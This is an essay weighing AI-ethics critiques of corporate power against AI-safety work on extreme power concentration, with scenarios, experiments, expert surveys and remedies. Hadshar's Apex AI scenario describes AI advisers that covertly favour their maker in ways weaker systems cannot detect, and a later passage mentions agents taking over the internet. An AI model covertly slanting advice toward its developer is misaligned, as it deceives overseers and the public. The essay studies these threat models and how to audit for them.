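| No human group keeps control | None | Without counterpart |

The extensions are the hardest to judge. The French case manager whom Rachel Thomas described could no longer correct the algorithm's mistake, but was still in the job. Hadshar is worried about officials who have been replaced altogether. More capable software and further staff cuts would be enough to turn the first situation into the second, so it is fair to call this the same process. But the consequences change, because a case manager who can't overrule the algorithm can still talk to a journalist or go on strike, while an AI system would do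 neither unless somebody had designed it to.

The claim to be new looks weakest on public understanding. Hadshar uses the term "epistemic interference" for the ways people could lose the ability to see what is happening and act together. Companies might keep their most capable systems secret, AI advisers might favour their makers, and lobbyists could use AI to tailor persuasion to each member of Congress. In *New 80k problem profile*, her announcement of the profile, she wrote that she had found "surprisingly little analysis" of how this could happen concretely, how much it mattered or how to stop it. She hoped she had missed existing work, but thought it more likely that there was not much.

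Abdalla and Abdalla's study and Whittaker's essay had already covered part of the question, namely how a powerful industry can influence what independent experts investigate. Neither covered an AI system that gives slanted advice to millions of people, so Hadshar may have been right about that danger.

It is also unclear how the newer mechanisms fit together. Hadshar wrote in *New 80k problem profile* that she wished people better understood the relative importance of power grabs, gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse, since many proposed interventions help with only one. She and Davidson, who have written together about coups, disagree about how central power grabs are. She gives more weight than he does to wealth and to the public's understanding of events.

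### The Apex AI scenario

Hadshar's story about the fictional companies Apex AI and Paradox AI combines most of these mechanisms. Nobody stages a coup, but power ends up concentrated in the hands of a few human executives.

In 2029 Apex builds an AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists, and its systems begin to improve very quickly. Its competitors, including some in China, reach the same point within months. The American government fears that China will overtake the United States, so it puts all American AI development under a secret council of officials and laboratory executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

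Only the research breakthrough needs a highly capable AI. The rest is a kind of influence familiar to anyone who studies lobbying and public contracts. Apex is only a few months ahead of its rivals at this stage, but it uses that lead to win seats on the body that oversees it and then becomes that body's main supplier. With the government's help, it turns a temporary lead into a lasting position.

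By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue, and unemployment is rising. The council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers, while most citizens can use only limited versions of the technology. The president proposes blocking a merger between Apex and Paradox that would give the combined company control of 60 per cent of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models predict that blocking the merger would let China overtake the United States and cause an economic collapse, and the proposal fails. The council's AI systems all run on Apex technology and favour Apex in ways too subtle for less advanced systems to detect.

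The merger is an ordinary problem of market power, and a company does not need superhuman AI to produce a favourable economic forecast or to warn about China. The tax revenue and the workforce do require AI that can replace people on an enormous scale. Without them, the government could refuse Apex with much less harm to itself. The hidden bias requires Apex's systems to be far more capable than any that others could use to check them.

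By 2035 the American economy has tripled in size and other countries have stagnated. The two companies' systems draft most of the council's proposals, evaluate the options and determine what information reaches its other members. They also filter the news and advice the public receives. The executives could take over the council openly but do not need to.

This last stage depends heavily on the new mechanisms. A lobbyist today can draft a bill, but rival lobbyists, civil servants and reporters can read it and object. In Hadshar's story, all of them get their information through systems that the same two companies control. Someone who studied only the market and political power of companies would expect Apex to try to influence the council, but would have no particular reason to expect almost everyone who might oppose Apex to lose the ability to notice the attempt.

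Taking the AI workforce out of the story makes the difference clearer. Apex would still have seats on its own regulator, which would be bad. But it would have employees who could leak its plans, and it would face a government with other sources of tax revenue and a public with other sources of news. That is close to the moderate concentration of power that Hadshar contrasts with the extreme kind.

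### What the critics can answer

Critics of AI companies can reply that Apex had to be powerful before any of this could happen. It needed chips, data centres and expert staff to make its breakthrough, and very few organisations can afford them. Hadshar accepts that AI development is already concentrated for this reason, and cites an estimate that training xAI's Grok-4 model cost $480 million. If the later steps happen when nobody deals with the earlier ones, anyone who writes about the later steps has good reason to cite the researchers who explained where the companies' power came from.

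This reply works well for Apex but less well for a head of state. A president who wanted an army of personally loyal AI systems could buy them from five competing companies, none large enough to raise competition concerns, so breaking up the biggest AI companies would not stop him. Hadshar warns that closer government oversight makes it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials. The earlier literature on companies is therefore essential background to some of the new mechanisms but much less important to others.

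Critics can also say that everything new in the argument depends on capabilities that may never arrive. Hadshar largely concedes this. She told 80,000 Hours that if AI stopped advancing, she would worry only about a moderate concentration of power, within the historical range. Her profile lists several reasons the extreme version might not happen. AI might never become good enough at research or persuasion, cheaper methods might let more companies compete, and existing laws might prove strong enough. People who wanted to seize power might also hesitate to rely on AI if they feared it would turn on them.

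These doubts make the argument speculative, but it can still be original. An analysis of what would happen if AI replaced most workers describes something that a 2020 study of research funding did not, even if AI never replaces them. The critics' point does limit what safety researchers can claim about the present. Until AI can do most people's work, the observable concentration of power is mainly the kind the earlier literature described.

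### Whether AI research has begun to feed on itself

The story of Apex begins with automated AI research, so its plausibility depends largely on whether AI can speed up its own development. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a numerical argument that it will. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the computing power used to train leading models had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms were also reducing the computing needed for a given result to about a third each year, and Anthropic informally estimated that improvements made after the main training added another factor of three. Together, these amount to more than a thirtyfold improvement every year.

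The amount of thinking that AI systems can do was therefore growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Once it began to rival the human total, overall research effort would grow far faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that this would fit a century of technological progress into less than ten years, though progress would be slower in fields such as drug development, where researchers have to wait for experiments.

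None of these figures shows that AI research has begun to accelerate itself. Computing power grew because companies bought more chips, and people did most of the work on algorithms and later improvements. The estimates are also very uncertain. The 90 per cent confidence interval for growth in training compute from 2022 to 2024 was 1.5 to 11.8 times a year. The estimates date from early 2025, so they cannot show whether self-sustaining acceleration has begun since.

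Newer evidence would have to show that AI's research work was producing a self-sustaining acceleration, in which each new system sped up work on the next and progress kept getting faster without a matching rise in spending on chips and staff. If a company reports that AI writes most of its code, it may only be producing the same improvements with fewer programmers. Faster programming might not be enough either, because the company could still be waiting for the same experiments to finish on the same crowded computers. Even a real acceleration would not give one company lasting power if its rivals had their own soon afterwards, as they do in Hadshar's story.

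Steady progress would not refute the prediction either. The acceleration is expected only when AI's total research effort approaches that of humans, and until then progress could continue at its usual pace. Years of steady improvement would therefore be consistent both with the view that an intelligence explosion is coming and with the view that there will never be one.

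## The reply that the time horizon and the stakes differ

Safety researchers can accept that AI firms are already powerful and still say that they study a different problem, a concentration of power that has not happened yet, would go much further, and might never end. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the extreme case, in which a single country, company or person holds almost all the power in the world. A country or company with a temporary technological lead might get there by taking sources of power that nobody has exploited before, making its lead permanent.

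Hadshar uses present-day figures to show how far away this is. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, but over two billion live in electoral democracies, and global income inequality is falling. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1 per cent. People who suffer under one government or company may still get help from another.

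Permanence raises the stakes. When a faulty algorithm cut Tammy Dobbs's home care, a court case eventually exposed the error. Under a ruler nobody could remove, there might be no independent court, and the harm would also fall on everyone born later. Someone who holds this view can prioritize a fairly unlikely disaster without considering present harms trivial.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI, has ranked the dangers this way, though his main fear is that machines will replace people as the most intelligent beings. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, quotes him as calling this a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, which he said were happening now and "need to be confronted urgently". Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, complains that Gebru and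 Torres left out the words about urgency when they quoted Hinton.

### How much of the extreme case already exists

One way to test the claimed difference is to apply Stead and Hobbs's three conditions for the extreme case: acquiring power, disempowering a majority and entrenching the result. Today's AI firms meet part of the first condition and fall well short of the other two.

Stead and Hobbs describe three ways to acquire power through AI: having better software than everyone else, controlling the hardware, or gaining more than others from widely available AI. A few companies already control the hardware, given Nvidia's share of chip sales and the three cloud companies' share of computing capacity. Access to software is also unequal, since companies use some models they have not released to the public. But the definition requires enough power to severely disempower most people, and no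 firm has shown that it has this much. The largest firms also compete with one another, so it would be misleading to treat them as a single small group.

On the use of that power, the critics have documented severe harm to particular people, often by governments using automated systems. Stead and Hobbs imagine a company using its control of indispensable AI infrastructure to dictate terms to governments and industries and to resist regulation. Business customers who have to pay for AI features they never chose face a mild version of this. None of the main ethics texts shows that an AI firm has severely disempowered a majority of people.

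Critics can object to the word "majority". A woman who loses the help she needs to get out of bed is severely disempowered even if most people are doing well, and AI ethics researchers have written mostly about people like her. A high threshold is reasonable in a definition of extreme risk, but it excludes by design the people who have suffered most so far. Stead and Hobbs do acknowledge that repressive regimes and severe inequality already cause widespread disempowerment and death.

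The difference is greatest on entrenchment. Four of the five mechanisms that Stead and Hobbs list also appear in the writing on coups and gradual disempowerment: loyal AI systems, the loss of workers' leverage, a lead that reinforces itself, and dependence on AI. The fifth is that values built into AI systems could outlast the leaders who chose them. Only dependence has clearly begun, and only in some places. AI firms still need employees who can resign or leak documents. No lead has put a firm beyond challenge, since a newcomer, xAI, was among the AI Now Institute's leading companies by 2025. But Microsoft and Google were on the same list, and two promising start-ups of 2023 were not, which is some evidence that the largest companies are harder to displace than new ones.

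In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) apply a similarly strict test. Handing important decisions to AI does not permanently disempower people as long as they can take the decisions back, replace the system or change the institutions around it. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must explain why all these remedies would fail. The critics' evidence about present firms does not meet this test, and they never intended it to. Safety researchers' scenarios must also meet the test, and a large lead in AI is not enough to do so.

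### Why critics reject a line drawn by date

The firms that already control the chips, data and expertise are obvious starting points for a permanent concentration of power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of dangers from AI, describes how this could happen. People may come to need AI systems to take part in ordinary life while a handful of corporations control access to them. Their advantages in data and computing power then compound, making the concentration "nearly impossible to reverse once established". If this is right, present and extreme concentration are two stages of one process, and the earlier literature described the first stage.

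The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the first stage leads to the second. The AI Now Institute, which is at least as critical of the companies, thought in 2025 that their power was inflated and easy to disrupt. A company can also dominate a market for decades without controlling a government.

Critics have a better argument about timing. Nobody could be sure that a ruler's power was permanent until every attempt to remove them had failed, and by then it would be too late. People who fear permanence therefore have to act while someone is still acquiring power, and so have to pay attention to firms that exist now. Stead and Hobbs accept this in practice, since they want to identify interventions for each of their three conditions. Their definition explains why the extreme case deserves separate study, but it doesn't justify neglecting present firms.

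Yet a focus on the future can have that effect. The ethics statement in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) presents the view that the most urgent harms come from powerful states and companies using AI exactly as they intend, rather than from machines that escape control. On this view, researchers should weigh how likely a harm is now and how hard institutions are to change once set on a path, as well as how bad the worst case would be. An executive whose company is doing harm today would rather discuss an unnamed dictator in 2035, because nobody has to answer for what that dictator does. Writing about the extreme case doesn't have to be so vague, though, since Stead and Hobbs name real companies.

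Some recent work also fits poorly into a division by date. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the judgements of 272 experts on the chance of catastrophic harm from various AI risks between 2025 and 2030. One of these risks is "power centralization", in which groups with access to powerful AI systems gain power and resources and inequality grows as a result. An AI ethics researcher would recognise that description, though it comes from a study of near-term catastrophic risk. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) cites both political economists and AI safety researchers as having written at length about the subject.

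### Whether smaller harms can add up to a catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024), a philosopher who works in both communities, makes the most careful attempt to join the two horizons. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. In a decisive catastrophe, one abrupt event destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The usual example is a superintelligent machine that pursues a badly chosen goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and consumes everything people need to live. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms weaken society over the years, until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Climate change is similar, since no single emission does much damage.

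Kasirzadeh takes these smaller harms from those that AI ethics researchers already study: manipulation, security threats, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and corporate resistance to taxes has kept a basic income from working. A handful of technology conglomerates hold most AI capabilities, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. People can no longer tell real documents from fake ones.

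An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Unstable financial markets crash, and people who have spent years reading disinformation turn on one another. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. None of the earlier harms would have ended civilisation by itself.

Kasirzadeh wants central controls for decisive risk, similar to those on nuclear weapons, and for accumulative risk she wants many regulators who each watch one sector and share what they find. Financial supervisors already do something similar to the latter when they look for dangers to the whole banking system. She argues that treating social and existential risks as separate subjects leaves gaps where harms can build up unnoticed. Hinton made that separation in a 2023 interview with CNN, when he said that his worries were different from Gebru's,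 which he did not consider "existentially serious".

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its chances of recovery. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic supports her point about speed, but most institutions recovered from it. She leaves open how to identify the threshold beyond which recovery becomes impossible. Without a way to identify it, it is hard to tell whether a harm today is a step towards catastrophe or is bad only for the people who suffer it.

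Her distinction removes much of the difference in dates, because present harms become causes of a future catastrophe, but it removes less of the difference in subject. Her scenario ends in a collapse with nobody in charge, whereas extreme power concentration ends in an order too stable for anyone to overturn. The conglomerates in her scenario make society more unequal and fragile, but they don't end up ruling it.

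An accumulative route to permanent rule is easy to imagine, though. A few companies could become indispensable to one sector after another until no regulator dared to refuse them. Hadshar's story of Apex AI is close to this, and she told Qureshi that extreme concentration could happen without a coup, because existing checks and balances evolved to work at human speed. A coup using AI would be much more sudden. AI safety therefore covers both sudden and slow catastrophes, so the distinction doesn't separate it from AI ethics. Kasirzadeh also published her argument the year before Kulveit and colleagues wrote about gradual disempowerment, so interest in slow catastrophe did not begin with their paper.

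### The distraction argument

Many critics object less to the theory of future risk than to its effect on priorities. Their distraction argument is that speculative future risks draw attention and money away from present harms. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch likewise wanted to concentrate on known problems such as misinformation, biased training data and the loss of privacy.

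Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the argument formally. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- Technology executives come to dominate debates on policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians direct their legislative proposals at future developments.

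The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. The two premises entail the conclusion, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny at least one of them.

Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence for the claim about investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply and probably explains the growth in worry too. Extra investment could also pay for work on current harms. Swoboda and colleagues also point out that academics, politicians and civil society groups joined executives in signing the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk. This shows that executives were not alone in voicing this concern, but it doesn't show whose advice lawmakers followed. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute,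 which organised the pause letter, so the evaluation is not neutral.

Häggström questions whether the amount of attention available for AI is fixed. If a newspaper has one page a week for AI, a story about extinction displaces one about biased hiring software. But after running the extinction story, the editor might decide that AI deserves three pages, and then both subjects could gain. He cites two early studies that support this possibility, though he calls neither conclusive. Grunewald found that AI ethics received more attention and resources during the rest of 2023, after the spring's open letters, although ChatGPT's popularity could explain the increase. Friedrich found in an experiment that people who had first read about safety concerns gave more support to work on ethical problems.

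He also thinks much depends on whether the future danger is real. Meredith Whittaker has called existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", and if she is right, any effort spent on it is wasted. This answer works less well against warnings about extreme power concentration, because Whittaker has herself argued that a few companies dominate AI research. She could call the extreme version exaggerated, but she could hardly call the underlying problem imaginary. If she objected that these warnings are a distraction, she would have to mean that they draw attention away from actual companies and towards hypothetical rulers.

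### What readers worried about after seeing the headlines

The best direct test of the distraction argument comes from political science. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments that they ran in 2024 with 10,800 people, having registered their hypotheses in advance. The first, in February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

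In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks from AI. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. The main questions were whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were in the next ten years, and how much they would matter.

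Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, the headlines also raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points, whereas a distraction should have lowered it. The third experiment found a smaller rise, which was not statistically significant after correction for the large number of hypotheses. Participants in the third experiment also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

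One result favored the critics. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After the same correction, the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. "No consistent evidence of distraction" would describe the findings better than the article's title does.

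The experiments also measured only part of what critics fear. People can worry about two risks at once, but the money a foundation or the time a parliament spends on one is not available for the other. Reading five headlines also influences people much less than years of news coverage and lobbying. Hoes and Gilardi did not study how editors, donors or legislators behave. The immediate harms they discuss include bias, misinformation and job losses, but not the power of AI firms. Their results count against the claim that warnings about existential risk make the public stop caring about present harms, but they leave open whether such warnings affect funding, legislation or the scrutiny of companies.

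### Ethics for systems that are nearly here

Lazar thinks researchers should look ahead, but within limits. He defends a form of anticipatory ethics that tries to identify a new technology's moral problems early enough to change how people build it. He argues that AI needs this because progress is fast, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and developers can still alter the systems. A discovery can also reach the public very quickly, since a company can release a new model as an update to software that billions of people already use.

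Lazar's most telling example comes from AI ethics, where researchers warned early that careless use of machine learning would discriminate against minorities. He credits them with reducing the eventual harm, though he does not measure by how much. If he is right, AI ethics owes some of its success to warnings about harms that had not yet happened on a large scale, which makes it awkward for anyone in the field to dismiss a danger only because it lies in the future.

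Critics say that such work spreads hype, assumes that technology determines the future, and relies on bad predictions. Lazar accepts that much writing on existential risk is too deterministic, because it assumes that superintelligent AI would kill everyone regardless of the society around it. He proposes that researchers stay within the "technological horizon", the possible worlds we can reasonably understand from what we know about current AI and institutions. Within that range, they should make conditional claims about what would become more likely if AI systems gained a certain ability, without predicting how everything will turn out.

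Lazar applies this method to AI agents, which carry out long tasks without direct supervision. A few platform companies already have considerable power over their users. If those companies supply the agents, he expects strong pressure towards further concentration, though he does not call it inevitable. The argument depends on a forecast of what agents will be able to do, which is typical of AI safety, and on an account of who owns the platforms, which the critics supplied. Either alone would give a much poorer idea of who is likely to gain power.

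AI that transforms almost every part of society is harder to reason about. Lazar suspects that even AI like this is within the horizon, because he thinks there is a real chance it will arrive within a decade and expects today's leading companies to build it with methods related to those they use now. If he is right, anyone who investigates those companies now is also working on the future problem.

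The time between the two problems has been getting shorter. According to Häggström, the most respected forecast of 2020 put the median date for transformative AI three decades away, but by 2024 many estimates had fallen below ten years. He proposed dropping the labels "near-term" and "long-term". Lazar recalls that in mid-2022 people commonly described AI as a patchwork of narrow, brittle skills. By 2025 he was writing about general-purpose models that could use more computation on harder problems and review their own reasoning. Hadshar last updated her profile in December 2025, and the breakthrough in her story happens in 2029, now three years away.

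Forecasts still vary widely, and a shorter forecast doesn't prove that the technology will arrive when predicted. But the progress of 2025 and 2026 has made it harder for critics to dismiss much more capable AI as a fantasy, and harder for safety researchers to say that they study a different era. Safety researchers can still argue that the harms they study differ in severity and permanence, whenever the technology arrives.

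## The view that both groups face one problem, and whether their remedies agree

Some people think the opponent both communities share matters more than the quarrel over who said what first. Gideon Futerman made the fullest case for this view in *We are fighting a shared battle* (2023), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Readers were discussing it by 16 March 2023, about two weeks before DAIR answered the pause letter. Futerman's field was solar geoengineering, and he called himself a non-expert on AI governance.

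Futerman's argument starts from the fact that AI systems do harm only if somebody builds and deploys them. If the companies stopped, that would end the biased decisions that AI ethics researchers study and prevent the catastrophes that safety researchers fear. But the companies continue, and nobody outside them has the power to overrule them. Futerman concluded that the root cause of AI's harms, whatever their size, is the power of a few companies, chiefly OpenAI and DeepMind, to make decisions for everyone else without oversight.

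He thought this was true whatever one believed about the technology. If language models are only "stochastic parrots", the pursuit of general AI gives companies an excuse to gather power and ignore the damage they do. If superintelligence is close, the same pursuit could end in disaster. In both cases he wanted to restrict the research as well as the finished products.

Futerman told safety researchers that their critics had been "broadly correct" about the core of the issue, even if the critics had underestimated how bad the companies could make things. Few texts from that side acknowledge the critics so directly. The piece also appeared where people worried about extreme AI risks would see it, which makes it harder for later authors from that circle to say they couldn't have known about the earlier work, though it doesn't show that any particular author read the piece.

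### What each side would gain

Futerman thought AI ethics researchers had been better at countering hype than safety researchers, who might even have sped up AI development. By working with ethics researchers, safety researchers would therefore gain allies who knew how to make the public doubt AI companies.

In return, safety researchers could offer some technical methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce more of the kind they prefer. Futerman doubted that such methods would prevent a catastrophe, but thought they had made systems behave more ethically. Safety researchers also brought urgency and an interest in controlling research before its products reached anyone. Futerman argued that if regulators dealt with problems at that stage, AI ethics researchers would spend less time reacting to harm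 already done.

He wanted a broad political coalition that would use newspaper articles, protests, competition law, copyright suits, liability claims and controls on computing power. He cited as precedents the campaigns that had stalled solar geoengineering and restricted genetically modified crops and nuclear energy in some regions.

Something like this coalition now exists. The organisations behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* include the Future of Life Institute and Pause AI, which campaign on extreme risks, alongside the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation. However, signing a joint declaration is easier than agreeing on priorities. In the forum thread *In my experience, the vast majority of people in AI safety*, one participant reports that most people they have asked want to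 use other worries about AI to build support for shared policies. Another fears that alliances that blur their members' differing aims will backfire.

### How much opposition the shared diagnosis justifies

The most important objection to Futerman came from a commenter, David Mathers. If superintelligence isn't a danger, he wrote, the expected harm from AI is much smaller, and the benefits of developing it are more likely to outweigh the harm. Wind farms do some damage to wildlife, but that doesn't make them bad overall. So anyone arguing against AI companies has to show that the companies cause enough harm to justify opposing them, not just that they cause some.

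Futerman answered that even unintelligent systems could cause a catastrophe, for example if a government connected them to its nuclear weapons. Mathers pointed out that this danger called for a much narrower measure, such as keeping AI out of nuclear command. Futerman then said he was addressing people who already thought the present path too risky. He argued that it made little difference why they thought so.

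With that reply, his argument holds but addresses fewer people. Two people can agree that AI companies have too much power while one wants better wages for data workers and the other wants to stop the next training run. They can campaign together until a company offers the wages but continues training, which would satisfy the first person and not the second.

Another commenter, keller_scholl, objected that the coalition was wrong to target companies, or at least to target only them. Keller_scholl argued that governments had restricted geoengineering and genetically modified crops because they didn't consider them core national interests, but that the United States and China did consider AI one. Futerman replied that private companies were doing nearly all the work on the largest models, and that neither government would like the challenge to its power. If keller_scholl was right, weakening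 the companies might leave the technology with the state.

### Where experts rank centralised power

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests that concern about concentrated power is now common among specialists. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 participants took part in up to three rounds between September and November 2025. Each rated the risks they knew about, from a list of 24, on a scale from 1 (negligible harm) to 5 (catastrophic).

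These were the five most severe risks if companies and governments carry on as they are. The last column assumes they also take practical, affordable precautions.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | With precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
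| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Power centralization ranked fourth, but the differences among the top risks are too small to mean much. When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, 23.5 per cent included it, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 per cent. One participant called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits.

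The 18 per cent covers several kinds of catastrophe, including financial losses above $100 billion, more than a million deaths or a global collapse of democracy, so it is not the probability of a ruler whom nobody can remove. The category also includes inequality, so the experts may have had quite different outcomes in mind. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 12.1 to 24.8 per cent. People who volunteer for a study of AI risks may also be more worried than their colleagues.

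The panel put competitive dynamics, the danger that developers racing one another will release unsafe systems, almost level with power centralization. More competition is the obvious remedy for a market with too few companies, but it conflicts with the obvious remedy for a race, which is to reduce competition.

### Nine remedies compared

The table sets out the likely effects of nine remedies, although the details of a law or an agreement could change them.

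| Remedy | Mainly from | Effect on the power of today's firms | Effect on the dangers safety researchers fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust action | Critics | Blocks mergers or breaks up the largest firms | Makes a runaway lead less likely but may intensify the race |
| Public computing power | Critics | Gives researchers an alternative to company clouds | Helps independent testers but puts officials in charge of the machines |
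| Labour organisation | Critics | Gives workers and creators a say over terms | Works only while companies need people |
| Limits on deployment | Critics | Keep company products out of some decisions | Slow the replacement of officials and soldiers but not secret development |
| Licensing | Safety | Favours firms that can afford to comply | Lets a government stop a dangerous system |
| Restricted model access | Safety | Leaves the best systems with their makers | Reduces misuse by outsiders but not by insiders |
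| Government-led project | Safety | May control the firms or make one of them indispensable | Reduces racing but leaves few people in command |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Safety | Open firms to some outside inspection | Could expose systems that secretly serve a few people |
| Coordinated slowing | Safety | Tends to preserve the leaders' position | Gives more time to make systems safe |

The two sides' interests coincide most clearly on limits to deployment. Rachel Thomas wants timely appeals, which require an official who understands the case and can overrule the software. Hadshar fears that governments will lose such officials. A law that kept competent officials in charge of welfare claims would help with both problems, at least in the department that handles those claims.

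Public computing power could help both sides too. Critics want it for universities, and safety researchers need auditors who don't depend on the company they inspect. But a public cloud large enough for academic research might be far too small for auditors to examine a leading company's best system.

Licensing is the safety remedy most likely to worsen the concentration of power that worries the critics. Suppose a government requires $10 million of independent tests before anyone can release a model. A company with tens of billions in revenue will hardly notice the cost, but a university will give up on releasing one. If the government exempted models below a certain size, the rule would restrain only the largest developers. The critics would then have much less to object to, though the rule could still hold back a small company that hoped to grow past the threshold.

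Restricted access has a similar drawback. If a developer withholds a model with strong hacking abilities from the public, criminals can't use it, but the developer and its chosen customers can. Releasing the model freely would reduce their advantage but allow more misuse. The reduction might be small, because the best models may stay ahead of open ones, as *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* points out.

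Antitrust action can worsen the risks that concern safety researchers. Splitting one leading laboratory into three would prevent it from dominating the market, but would also give all three a reason to skip tests to beat each other. A merger could reduce that pressure, but would bring the world closer to Hadshar's story of Apex and Paradox.

### Who should be allowed to cooperate

Competition law matters to both sides because an agreement between rivals to hold back their products looks much like a cartel, whatever the reason for it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter laboratories from testing models together or sharing safety information, even when this would clearly do good. He seeks ways to allow such cooperation while keeping the core principles of competition. Felstead (2026), in *Can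 Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that the same law might prevent the coordinated pause that Anthropic had suggested.

People whose work AI companies use also need an antitrust exemption. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* proposes that journalists, researchers and artists negotiate jointly with AI companies over the use of their work. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so a writer who bargains alone has little to sell once the text is public. The companies that can gather and process everyone's information then keep most of its value. If thousands of writers withheld their work together, a company would have more reason to pay them or accept limits on how it used the material. But joint price-setting by competitors can break antitrust law, so the paper proposes that regulators create a "safe harbor", a rule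 specifying which joint ventures are lawful.

Both exemptions would let competitors act together, but they would have nearly opposite effects on the distribution of power. A writers' guild gives people with little leverage some way to resist, while an agreement between the leading laboratories gives more discretion to companies that already have a great deal of it. This is a reason to keep the laboratories' exemption narrow and to let outsiders see what they agree to, but not a reason to forbid them from sharing a warning about a dangerous flaw.

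The proposal also asks AI safety advocates to support collective bargaining as a way to keep power out of the hands of a few AI operators. They have some reason to do so now, but if AI systems eventually produce most of the valuable information themselves, the guild will lose its leverage for the same reason that strikers would.

### The proposals to pace frontier development

These conflicts became practical on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow improvements in its most capable models. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports his view that an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time well. AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that he feared a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet within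 six to twelve months.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) sets out the plan's three steps. First, every leading developer would give outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so that they could check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. Second, laboratories in democratic countries would adopt common rules. Third, the United States would coordinate with China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

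Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing the manifestos of technology executives, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks the plan would benefit Anthropic, which he regards as winning the race. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that those supervisors are there because the government requires them, and that such monitoring fails without the threat of heavy fines.

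Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earned a fifth as much for similar work alongside its staff would eventually apply to join the company, while evaluators on equal pay would probably depend on the same funders. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. His argument resembles Abdalla and Abdalla's 2020 argument about university research, so anyone designing independent audits of AI companies has good reason to read the older literature on research capture.

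Embedded evaluators could still discover problems that no outsider would see. Their reports would be more useful if a public body paid the evaluators and could punish a company that obstructed them. Karpf cites a related suggestion from Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, that the commission could enforce the rules far more aggressively and hold the companies liable for harm.

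Karpf's charge that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself is only partly fair. By June 2026, when he published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had already called for mandatory testing, Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, made the opposite complaint about that proposal, objecting to letting the government block models that failed safety tests. It compared this to drug companies designing an approval process too costly for makers of generic drugs.

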